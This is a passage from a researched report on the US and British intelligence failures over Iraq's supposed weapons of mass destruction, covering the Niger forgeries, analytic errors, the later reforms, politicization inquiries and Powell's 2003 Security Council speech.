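Vice President Cheney asked for more information, and in February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador who knew people in Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but recalled that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He had taken this to mean uranium, and had let the matter drop because of the UN sanctions. His account was evidence against a sale, but anyone who already believed Iraq wanted uranium could find some support in it.

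The agencies wrote in the October estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium from Africa. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim "highly dubious". It was not among the key judgments, and only the Energy Department relied on it much.

A few days after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. That same month, the State Department's bureau warned the other agencies that the documents might be fake. CIA officers who received the documents kept no copies and sent none to headquarters, because the embassy was already sending them to the State Department. The CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for them for several months. The CIA kept telling senior officials that Iraq was seeking African uranium, without mentioning the doubts. In January 2003, nobody in the agencies asked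 the White House to remove the claim from the president's State of the Union address.

The United States then gave copies to the IAEA, which saw at once that they were forgeries. The letterhead was wrong, the signatures were false, and officials and government bodies had the wrong titles. The supposed agreement cited a law that was out of date. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which any calendar would have shown was a Friday. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the papers were fakes. The CIA agreed four days later, according to Kerr, and withdrew the three original reports in early April, when the invasion was under way.

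The Iraq Survey Group learned of only two Iraqi contacts with Niger after 1998. An Iraqi ambassador had gone there to invite its president to Iraq, and a minister from Niger had come to Baghdad to talk about buying oil. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had been careless with other leads too. The Navy had passed on the telephone number of someone who claimed to know about Iraq's search for uranium, and by July 2004 nobody had called it.

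### Tanker trucks and 500 tonnes

In 1999 the agencies estimated Iraq's chemical stockpile at between 10 and 100 tonnes, mainly because of what Iraq had failed to account for. In October 2002 they raised the minimum to 100 tonnes. They based the new maximum of 500 tonnes on how much Iraq had owned before the Gulf War and how much it could deliver to a target. The following month they admitted that they had "almost no information" on the stockpile's size, composition or location, but in January 2003 they repeated their October figures.

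The agencies also claimed that Iraq had made much of this stock in the past year, and for this they relied mainly on satellite images. From March 2002 analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. Some were a distinctive kind of tanker known as the Samarra type, which Iraq had used when moving chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts reasoned as follows:

1. Samarra trucks at a depot were a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.
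2. There were so many of these movements that Iraq must already have issued chemical weapons to its forces.
3. To have enough to issue, Iraq must have resumed production within the past year.

The first step was wrong, which made the second and third worthless. A depot that stores ordinary ammunition has good reason to keep a water tanker for fighting fires. After the war the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, reexamined one of the most suspicious sites, drawing on interviews with the site's former commanders. It concluded that the Iraqis had been doing routine maintenance and moving conventional supplies.

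Iraq may not even have been moving more trucks than before. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and expanded it sharply in March 2002, when analysts began to notice the activity. They had few earlier images of some depots for comparison. Many analysts did not know that coverage had increased, so they wrongly concluded from the additional images that traffic had increased.

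Reports from human sources added little. One described a castor oil factory that could be used to make sarin, a nerve agent. The analysts knew that castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, but decided that the factory could probably make both. An Iraqi chemist claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. The analysts recognised this as absurd but accepted his statement that Iraq had learned to stabilise VX, another nerve agent.

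In the October estimate, agencies formally dissented on the nuclear programme and the drone, but none did on chemical weapons. Yet a senior analyst told the commission that he and some colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they thought that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

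### From hypothesis to presumption

The analysts had sensible reasons to suspect that Iraq still had weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied about them for years. The agencies had also badly underestimated its nuclear program. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. The WMD Commission blamed the analysts for letting their suspicion turn into a presumption, so that they came to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself.

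Analysts set a very high standard of proof for concluding that Iraq was not rebuilding its weapons programmes. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only a well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that after 1998 the agencies had no human sources inside Iraq reporting on its weapons, so the analysts were unlikely to receive any evidence that could have changed their minds. The Security Council could require Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, but the analysts' job was to estimate what Iraq probably had.

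The presumption also affected how analysts treated evidence against it. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the Army centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story". Some analysts suggested that the wall in the satellite images was a temporary structure meant to deceive the United States. In a memorandum about the mobile plants, the CIA told a senior official that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". Analysts and intelligence officers tended to assume that Iraqis who denied that the weapons existed were lying or ill-informed. When UN inspectors returned and found no weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience, although they would have treated a discovery there as confirmation.

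Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the council that produces the estimates, thought the commission had missed part of the explanation. In the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, she wrote that UNSCOM had come to know more about Iraq than any government did, and that in the mid to late 1990s it began to doubt that large stocks remained. American analysts found it hard to accept that a UN body might know better. She also pointed out that analysts are rarely discouraged from describing the worst case, because their profession exists to warn of danger. Analysts told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case in 2002 because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had, but they did not explain this in the estimate.

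### Repetition, layers and haste

The agencies attributed their information about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, while the others had supplied one each. CIA reports usually did not show whether several of them came from the same person, so an analyst could easily mistake one source's repeated claims for agreement among several sources. The president and his senior advisers faced the same problem with the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the CIA delivered each morning. When an official asked a question about one article, the answer often became another article, so a claim could seem well supported even if all the articles relied on one source.

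Both inquiries also criticised what they called layering, in which analysts build one judgment on another and forget how uncertain the first one was. If an argument has three steps, and each is 70 per cent likely if the previous one is true, the conclusion is only about 34 per cent likely. An analyst who treats each step as settled once it seems probable will believe the conclusion anyway. Analysts reasoned this way when they inferred new chemical production from the tanker trucks.

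The agencies wrote the October estimate in about three weeks, though such documents normally take months. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate report, the drafters took much of the text from older papers, and analysts from the different agencies had one main all-day meeting to go through it. No outside experts reviewed the draft. A senior official said there would have been no point, because they would only have been "an amen chorus". The published key judgment on chemical and biological weapons stated as fact that Iraq had them. Two CIA analysts said afterwards that it should have begun with words such as "we judge that".

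The committee nevertheless concluded that haste had not caused the fundamental errors, and most of the analysts agreed that more time would not have changed their main judgments. The dispute over the tubes suggests that they were right, because it had gone on since the spring of 2001 without anyone settling it by comparing the tubes with an Iraqi rocket. Tenet told the committee that he had not known of the disagreement until September 2002. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, though critics have disputed that finding.

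### What other countries' services believed

Defenders of the American agencies have pointed out that other major intelligence services also thought Iraq had banned weapons. If so many services made the same mistake, perhaps the evidence available at the time supported that conclusion.

The commission accepted part of this defence. It agreed that the suspicion was reasonable, and that even an excellent spy might not have settled the matter, because only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up weapons. But it thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew. Whatever other governments believed, the agencies could have found the weaknesses in the evidence about the tubes and Curveball before the war.

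The commission also questioned how much weight the agreement among intelligence services deserved. Friendly services had shared many of their reports and even their analysis, often without saying where the information came from. Two services could therefore rely on the same person and each take the other's report as independent support. In 2001 several services receiving Curveball's reports met and judged the core of his story reliable, although none had been able to verify it.

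The other services did not agree on everything either. Britain's intelligence committee thought that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges but saw no definitive evidence that it meant to. The commission described the Australian assessments of the tubes as "inconsistent and changeable". The services shared a general suspicion of Iraq, but this did not independently support the specific American claims.

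### The rules adopted afterwards

In 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The director's office (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 on 21 June 2007, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. ODNI's fuller *Analytic Standards* (2015) has since replaced it. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate information from their own assumptions, assess plausible alternative explanations and say when a judgment has changed. A companion directive sets out how to cite sources.

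The directive also assigns percentage ranges to words of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts must distinguish likelihood from their confidence in a judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst might think an event likely but have low confidence because the judgment rests on one untested source. The directive forbids stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them.

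These rules would have exposed several weaknesses in the October estimate. The estimate would have had to say that its claim about mobile plants relied overwhelmingly on Curveball, whom the agencies had never questioned. It could not properly have stated as fact that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. It would also have had to identify the Samarra trucks as the main support for the claim of new chemical production, and to say what would follow if the trucks were carrying water.

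The rules would have done less to counter the presumption itself. CIA analysts had considered and rejected the possibility that the tubes were for rockets, and they could have complied with a rule on alternatives by explaining why. The agencies had also stated their confidence in 2002, and they had high confidence in their judgments on biological and chemical weapons, which were wrong. The directive also governs what analysts write and does not require the people who handle a source to find out whether he is telling the truth.

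The agencies also changed how they withdrew false reports. By 2005 the Defense Department's human intelligence service had begun reissuing a fabricator's reports with a warning attached, and the CIA's director was working on a similar system for all the agencies. Attaching warnings would have kept the man linked to the Iraqi National Congress out of the October estimate, but it would not have stopped analysts from using Curveball, because nobody formally declared him a fabricator until 2004. In 2005 the agencies still could not trace electronically which finished papers had used a bad report.

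Directive 203 was still in force in April 2026, when ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included it. Officials still judge intelligence by it. In 2025 the CIA reviewed an earlier assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 American election. The reviewers criticised the haste and some of the sourcing but found the assessment consistent with the directive, according to an opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama treason allegation* (2025). Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had accused the agencies of conspiring to mislead the public.

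Gabbard herself later used the standards as grounds for withdrawing intelligence. In *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*, Lillis reported that near the end of her time in office Gabbard rescinded two assessments of "Havana Syndrome", an unexplained illness among American spies and diplomats. The agencies had thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. In her memorandum, Gabbard said the assessments misdescribed sources and left out information, according to Ingber's *Tulsi Gabbard rescinds the intelligence community's AHI assessments*. The directive is meant to prevent these faults, but a director who disliked a conclusion could also use them as a pretext for withdrawing it.

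There is stronger reason to doubt that the agencies still follow the rule that analysis must be independent of politics. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, and his deputy. Just Security reported that she did so within days of the release of an assessment, and that she had responded to its earlier leak by reaffirming her support for the administration's position. Her deputy chief of staff said that the two officials had been politicising intelligence. The dismissals give analysts a reason to fear reaching unwelcome judgments, though they do not prove that analysts have since changed any. ODNI reviews samples of finished intelligence against the standards and reports the results to Congress. Foreign governments cannot make the same check, because most of the documents are secret.

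## Whether politics shaped the intelligence

Politicization means bending intelligence, or its public use, to fit a policy that leaders already prefer. Critics of the Iraq war have used the word for different things. Officials may press analysts to change a judgment. They may also leave the judgment alone but exaggerate it in public, or quote only the parts that suit them. Analysts may keep their doubts to themselves without being told to, because they can tell which answers are welcome.

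The evidence of political influence is uneven. Officials pushed analysts hard, mostly about terrorism, but no inquiry found that this pressure changed a judgment about Iraq's weapons. Exaggeration is well documented in Washington and London. There are also clear signs that some analysts held back doubts, though it is hard to say how much difference this made.

### What each inquiry could examine

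Five official inquiries dealt with the question, but not every one examined all of it, though people often quote their verdicts as if they had. In February 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee decided to examine the agencies first, including any pressure on them, and later compare officials' public statements with the intelligence. It published the first part that July, four months before a presidential election, and the comparison, *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008), four years later. The White House refused to show the committee the President's Daily Briefs, so the committee could not fully establish what the agencies had told the president.

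The WMD Commission saw the briefs on Iraq's weapons, but its mandate covered only the intelligence agencies. In a footnote quoted in The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls*, it called policymakers' use of the intelligence a "separate issue".

In Britain, Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a 2004 review of how the government had gathered, assessed and used intelligence. He could not examine the reasons for going to war, and the Liberal Democrats refused to take part because they thought the remit too limited, according to the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). Sir John Chilcot, a member of Butler's committee, later chaired a much broader inquiry into British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009. He published its report in July 2016.

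| Inquiry | On pressure | On public use of the intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2004 | No evidence that officials tried to pressure analysts on weapons | Postponed, apart from a paper the agencies themselves published |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | No judgment changed under political pressure | Outside its mandate |
| Senate, 2008 | Not the subject of its comparison | Many weapons claims matched the flawed intelligence; claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda did not |
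| Butler, 2004 | No deliberate distortion in the assessments | The government's dossier lost important warnings, but ministers did not set out to mislead |
| Chilcot, 2016 | No evidence that the prime minister's office improperly influenced the dossier's text | The government presented the threat with unjustified certainty |

### Pressure on analysts

The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people, and no analyst said that officials had pressured them to alter an assessment of Iraq's weapons. When the chairman, Pat Roberts, asked about pressure at a closed hearing in June 2003, one analyst stood up, but his complaint was about Cuba. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, had berated him for objecting to a line in a speech about Cuban biological weapons and later asked that he be removed from his post, though the analyst kept it.

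Vice President Cheney's visits to the CIA, about five to eight between September 2001 and February 2003, aroused particular suspicion. Analysts who briefed him said he listened and asked probing questions but did not push them towards an answer.

These denials are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number. Senior agency officials were in the room when Roberts asked his question, and an analyst who said that pressure had changed his judgment would have been admitting professional misconduct. Pressure might also have changed an analyst's judgment without his noticing.

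The evidence of pressure is better on a different subject, Iraq's supposed links with al-Qaeda. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization, who hears analysts' complaints, interviewed about two dozen people about a June 2002 paper on these links, and about half a dozen mentioned pressure from the administration. He told the committee that the "hammering" was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Everyone he asked denied going further than they thought right, though he believed most thought he was asking about pressure from inside the CIA. Some staff who delivered the CIA's work to policymakers thought the repeated questions were fair, because the agency's first answers had been "reflexive, pat and inadequate".

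In the summer of 2002, officials under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, prepared a briefing that accused the intelligence agencies of overlooking links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Two of them then joined a meeting where analysts were agreeing the text of a new paper. The analysts said they had never known policy staff to attend such a meeting. The two officials wanted fewer caveats and a different tone. The analysts changed some of the paper but kept their conclusions. In September, Feith's staff took their own version to the White House without telling Tenet. The committee could not check exactly what had changed in the paper because the CIA would not give it the draft.

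Republicans and Democrats on the committee drew opposite conclusions from this record, as the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported. The Republicans stressed that no analyst had reported being pressured. Three Democrats, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, called the August meeting clear evidence of politicization but acknowledged that the analysts "did not buckle".

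Robert Jervis, a Columbia University political scientist who studied intelligence failures, argued that if political pressure had caused the errors, the agencies should have yielded most on whether Iraq had ties to al-Qaeda, where officials pushed hardest. They largely resisted on that question but were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, where officials had less need to push because most analysts already agreed with them.

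### Exaggeration in public

The agencies did some of the exaggerating themselves. In May 2002 a committee of senior officials at the White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons. Tenet released it on 4 October, three days after the agencies had finished the secret estimate. Its key judgments closely followed the estimate's but left out many of the qualifications. The public paper dropped the words "We judge that" from the statement that Iraq had biological agents. It also omitted the analysts' admission that they knew little about the chemical stockpile, and put the stockpile at "a few hundred" tonnes. According to the WMD Commission, the Defense Intelligence Agency had accepted the estimate's figure only because the wording showed how uncertain it was.

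The public paper also left out Air Force intelligence's dissent about the drone. It added that Iraq might use biological weapons "against the U.S. Homeland", a phrase that was not in the estimate's matching judgment. The agencies could not tell the Senate committee why the phrase was added.

Paul Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, was in charge of the paper. He told Senate staff that he had asked for "we" to be removed for reasons of style, because nobody had decided which part of the government would be named as the author. This may be true, but it does not explain the other cuts. A similar paper that the agencies published in 1998 used "we" only once and still made clear which claims were only probable. Pillar later said publicly that he regretted his part in the 2002 paper, because its purpose had been to strengthen the case for war.

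Politicians went further than the estimate, some of them before it existed. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the aluminium tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", although the Energy Department's specialists had disagreed for over a year. Cheney had said in December 2001 that a meeting in Prague between one of the September 11 hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer was "pretty well confirmed", but the agencies never confirmed it.

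The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, published in January 2004, counted forty caveats or conditions in the declassified parts of the October estimate, including fifteen uses of "probably". Officials usually dropped them when making the case in public.

The Senate's 2008 comparison focused on five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* reported that it largely cleared officials over their claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was pursuing a nuclear bomb, because the intelligence agencies had believed the same. The committee was much harsher about claims on terrorism. Its chairman, Rockefeller (2008), said in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* that it found no support in the intelligence for suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. The intelligence contradicted statements by Bush and Cheney that Saddam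 was prepared to give terrorists weapons to attack the United States. The available intelligence also did not substantiate some claims about weapons, such as Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's statement that Iraq had weapons facilities buried too deep for conventional bombs to reach.

Rockefeller also described how secrecy helped the administration, which could declassify a report that supported its case whenever it liked, while anyone who disclosed the doubts risked prosecution. He was a Democrat and a long-standing critic, so his summary is not neutral, but the committee adopted the report 10 to 5. Democrats held eight of the fifteen seats, so at least two Republicans voted for it.

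The administration blamed faulty intelligence, particularly the October estimate, as the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* noted. This is a fair defence of officials for claiming that Iraq had weapons, but it does not excuse them for presenting disputed judgments as certain, or for the claims about al-Qaeda, which the agencies had resisted.

### The Downing Street memo and the British dossier

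Many critics regard the Downing Street memo as proof that the Bush administration invented its evidence. The memo is an aide's record of a meeting on 23 July 2002 at which the British prime minister, Tony Blair, discussed Iraq with senior ministers and officials. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had just returned from Washington. According to the memo, he reported that military action was "now seen as inevitable" and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The Sunday Times published the memo in May 2005, a month after the WMD Commission reported.

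The memo is good evidence that a well-placed ally thought Bush had chosen war eight months before the invasion and was assembling a case for it. But it is a note-taker's summary of one man's impressions, and it does not show that anyone forged intelligence or told an analyst what to conclude. In his 2007 memoir, Tenet wrote that Dearlove said he had objected to the word "fixed", but also that Dearlove thought people around Cheney were playing fast and loose with the evidence. The memo also records someone asking what would happen if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction on the first day of the war, which they would not have needed to ask if they had invented the weapons.

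Butler found other evidence that British policy had changed before the intelligence did. The government decided in early 2002 that it needed to act more strongly against Iraq, but no new intelligence had prompted this. Officials recognised in March that military action would require "incontrovertible" proof of large-scale Iraqi activity, and that their evidence was not good enough. More intelligence arrived over the summer. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees assessments for British ministers, made firmer judgments but kept warning that its information was limited.

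On 24 September the government published a dossier in the committee's name, the first public document the committee had produced. Blair wrote in the foreword that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Readers could not see the committee's warnings, and Butler said that publishing the dossier with the committee's authority had led people to put more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear". The dossier also claimed that Iraq could deploy some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler concluded that the underlying report was unclear and that the committee should not have included the claim in that form. Four days after publication, Bush repeated the claim in a radio address and attributed it to the British government.

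According to a summary by BASIC (2018), a disarmament research group, Butler found that the dossier went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available" but not beyond them, and that the government had not deliberately tried to mislead. He did criticise Blair for calling the dossier's account "extensive, detailed and authoritative", as PBS (2004) reported. Chilcot was more severe. He accepted that Blair believed what he wrote, but concluded that the intelligence had not established it beyond doubt and that the committee should have told Blair so. The government therefore overstated its evidence for something it believed.

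### Doubts that went unspoken

The WMD Commission found "no evidence" of politicization, but it also described an atmosphere in which some analysts sensed that doubts would not be welcome. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that nobody had pressed his department to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say the opposite. This helps explain why the department accepted the nuclear judgment after rejecting the main evidence for it.

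The CIA's definition of politicization includes skewing judgments, even unintentionally, to please policymakers. The Energy Department analyst's remark comes close to describing that, and the commission's verdict seems too generous.

Other people at the agencies had concluded that their doubts no longer mattered. The day before Powell addressed the Security Council, a CIA official emailed a colleague who had raised concerns about Curveball. He wrote that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that "the Powers That Be" were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. He still thought that he and his colleague owed somebody "a sentence or two of warning".

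In Britain, Brian Jones, the chief weapons specialist on the Defence Intelligence Staff, and his staff objected that the dossier was too certain about chemical and biological weapons. His superiors overruled him based on a report they did not show him. Butler later found that his concerns had been justified and that the specialists should have seen the report. Jones described the episode in his book *Failing Intelligence*, which the Federation of American Scientists called a "grim but instructive case study".

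Speaking up after the invasion could also get analysts into trouble. The CIA analyst who discovered in 2003 that Curveball had lied about his past told the commission that his office director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of "making waves". He had to leave the CIA's weapons analysis centre, as did a colleague who had pressed for a new assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. These cases came too late to explain the 2002 estimate, but they show how the centre's managers treated dissent.

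These problems could have arisen without pressure from politicians. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of analysts at the weapons centre said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's whole analytical branch. The survey may understate the problem at the centre, since analysts who had been pushed out would not have answered as members of it. The Senate committee also found in its 2004 report that the agencies had not used their formal methods for challenging assumptions, according to the Iraq Inquiry's summary.

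Rockefeller, Levin and Durbin thought it "no coincidence" that the errors in the October estimate all made Iraq look more dangerous. The agencies' fear of missing another threat after September 11 could have had the same effect. The Carnegie researchers cited a retired Israeli general, Shlomo Brom, who found a similar habit in his country's intelligence services. An analyst is praised as a hero if his bleak warning comes true, and people are too relieved to blame him if it does not.

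### Why the assessments changed in 2002

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) based its case for politicization on timing. It found that American assessments had generally been cautious until 2002 and then changed sharply. In September of that year the Defense Intelligence Agency still wrote that there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. Weeks later, the agencies judged in the October estimate that production had resumed. Carnegie concluded that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies in 2002, under pressure that appeared "unusually intense".

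The researchers reached this conclusion before the official inquiries had described the secret evidence. The agencies had received new information: Curveball's reports from 2000, the tubes in 2001 and the satellite images of trucks in 2002. The evidence was poor, but it gave analysts who believed it a reason to change their minds that was unrelated to the White House. After the Senate report, the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Patterns* (2004) still held that poor analysis could not be the only reason for such a dramatic shift. That is plausible, but the timing of the shift alone cannot prove it.

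Jervis thought ordinary reasoning explained most of the failure. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the analysts' inferences were plausible given how Saddam had behaved. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. He also pointed out that intelligence services in countries whose governments opposed the war believed Iraq had weapons. But he accepted that the political atmosphere in Washington had discouraged critical thinking and encouraged excessive certainty.

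Pillar, who saw the same events from inside, gave politics a larger role. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2006, he said the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and had not even asked for the October estimate. He compared the atmosphere to a strong wind blowing in one direction, and said analysts might bend with it unconsciously. But he did not think the White House had created the belief in Iraq's weapons, which the Clinton administration and most Western governments had shared.

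In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that leaders are most likely to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and need to win over critics at home. Intelligence agencies are valuable allies in such a dispute because the public assumes they know secrets. Bush and Blair were both in this position by the autumn of 2002. The theory may also explain why the agencies were slow to reconsider after endorsing the case in public. Butler said he was surprised that Britain had not re-evaluated its intelligence in early 2003, when UN inspectors were finding almost nothing.

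These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Jervis better explains why analysts believed Iraq had weapons, while Pillar and Rovner explain more of why governments sounded so certain and why the agencies did not reconsider their conclusions.

### What lying, exaggeration and error predict

The cause of the failure matters to other governments because it affects how they should treat the next American accusation. There is little evidence that officials knew Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and lied about it. The United States reportedly sent special forces into Iraq before the main invasion, partly to find the weapons, which suggests that officials believed they existed. But some officials who sincerely believed in the weapons still misled people about how good the evidence was.

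A government that thinks the Americans lied about Iraq's weapons would distrust any accusation that benefited the United States. Seeing more of the intelligence would not reassure it much, because officials willing to invent a charge could also invent the evidence.

Exaggeration calls for a different kind of caution, because it suggests that the next accuser has real suspicions but has left out caveats and dissents. The risk is greatest when the accuser is already campaigning for a policy that the accusation would support. Another government could then learn a good deal by asking how the judgment was originally worded, which agencies disagreed, and whether the policy came before the evidence.

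Honest error is harder to guard against, because examining the accuser's motives would not expose it. It is most likely when the accused state is secretive and has cheated before, since analysts then have little information and good reason to suspect the worst. Independent inspectors might expose the error if the accuser was willing to change its mind when they found nothing.

The reforms after 2004 dealt mainly with errors in intelligence work. Directive 203 binds analysts, but not a president or secretary of state who quotes them. Senators Rockefeller, Levin and Durbin had warned in their additional views to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report that better collection and analysis would be "powerless" to stop politicians from slanting the results.

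## The case put to the Security Council and how inspectors tested it

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council. He spoke for about 90 minutes, played three recordings of Iraqi officers and showed satellite photographs and drawings. *Stories from the UN Archive* (Global Issues, 2024) describes him holding up a small vial to show how little anthrax had shut down the US Senate in 2001. He told the Council that he was giving it "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence", according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003).

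Most members still wanted to continue the inspections. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for ten weeks, and before the war began they were able to check some of what Powell had said.

### How officials prepared the speech

The speech began as a reply to Iraq's declaration. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy at the White House, asked the CIA in December 2002 for a presentation on Iraq's failure to comply. The NSC thought the first draft was less detailed than the October estimate, so an intelligence officer added material and rewrote it as a speech. On 24 January the NSC asked for more because it thought the nuclear case was weak. Four days later the officer learned that Powell would deliver the speech.

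Vice President Cheney's office also sent Powell's speechwriters a document of more than forty pages setting out the case the administration wanted him to make. The Senate committee did not ask for this document, and the CIA refused to give the committee its own early versions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. This makes it hard to tell where some of the errors began.

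Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters going through the text with analysts. A State Department official said that Powell had ruled out any claim with only one source, but two CIA participants had not heard of such a rule. On 31 January the State Department's intelligence bureau graded the claims in the draft, from one star for a plausible claim to five for a "smoking gun". It considered 38 items weak or unsubstantiated, and Powell's team removed or changed 28 of them.

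The deleted passages included a warning that terrorists might come through Baghdad and pick up biological weapons. Powell was also going to say that the aluminium tubes were so delicate that one would lose its shape if he rolled it under his hand on the table. Engineers at the Energy Department later said this was false. Powell did not mention African uranium either, although Bush had in his State of the Union address eight days earlier.

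Other doubtful claims stayed in the speech. Powell said that Iraqi agents were driving secret files around the countryside, a claim the bureau had twice questioned. He also said that Saddam's son Qusay had ordered the removal of banned weapons from the palaces and that a dozen experts were under house arrest, both of which the bureau had marked "WEAK". On 3 February its analysts called the draft "vastly improved". They still objected to the words "we know that" before claims the agencies had only heard from informants, but Powell used "we know" throughout the speech.

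The bureau's analysts were the strongest sceptics in the government on the nuclear question, but even they assumed Iraq was hiding something. They gave five stars to the passages on Iraq's past deception and suggested that Powell ask why anyone should trust Iraq about recent work when it was "still lying" about the old questions. The Los Angeles Times noted that they did not challenge the claim about mobile biological plants. Their review removed many bad details from the speech, but it was unlikely to expose a mistake they shared.

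### Three intercepted calls

The first recording was from 26 November 2002, the day before inspections resumed. A colonel told a general that he had a "modified vehicle" from the Al-Kindi company and asked what to say if the inspectors saw it. The general worried that the unit had "something left", and the colonel replied that they had "evacuated everything". State Department analysts agreed that the officers were hiding prohibited equipment, but thought it was more likely to involve anti-aircraft missiles than the longer-range missiles suggested by the edited transcript. The vehicle might have broken the arms embargo on Iraq without being related to WMD.

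In the second call, on 30 January, an officer at Republican Guard headquarters spoke to an officer in the field about "forbidden ammo". According to the American translation on the screen, he said, "we sent you a message to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas." When Powell repeated the line to the Council, he changed the instruction to "clear out all of the areas" and added an order that was not in the translation: "Make sure there is nothing there."

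The change reversed the meaning. Inspectors had found a dozen empty chemical warheads two weeks before the call, and Iraq had promised to look for more, so a cooperating government would have sent an order to inspect scrap areas. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) quotes the Iraq Survey Group's later account of a meeting on 25 January, where the Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors told Republican Guard commanders that the government would hold them responsible for any banned weapons found in their units. The commanders then set up committees to make sure they had none left.

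The headquarters officer also told the other man to destroy the message, which was a fair reason for suspicion. But Powell could have made that point without altering the quotation. The journalist Bob Woodward wrote in *Plan of Attack*, which The Intercept cites, that Powell had decided to add his own interpretation to the rehearsed script.

In the third recording, one officer told another to remove the expression "nerve agents" wherever it came up in the wireless instructions. Powell said this confirmed that Iraq had nerve agents. The order was suspicious, but armies also mention nerve agents in instructions on how to protect their own soldiers. A CIA informant had reported in January that an Iraqi army corps was handing out masks and nerve agent antidote, and telling the troops that these were in case of an American chemical attack. The recording did not show whether the officers meant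 instructions for using nerve agents or for protecting against them.

### Satellite photographs

Powell admitted that he found the photographs hard to interpret and relied on specialists to explain them. One pair showed an ammunition depot at Taji. Powell said Iraq was storing chemical munitions in four bunkers visible in the first photograph, citing a special security building and a decontamination truck nearby. The truck was gone in the second photograph, taken on 22 December as UN vehicles arrived. Powell said this raised the suspicion that someone had warned Iraq of the inspection.

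The State Department's analysts had warned before Powell's speech that such trucks could be ordinary water tankers. Blix answered Powell nine days later in his *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003). He said that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected a visit, and that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart. He said the movement at the site could just as easily have been routine, and that his teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

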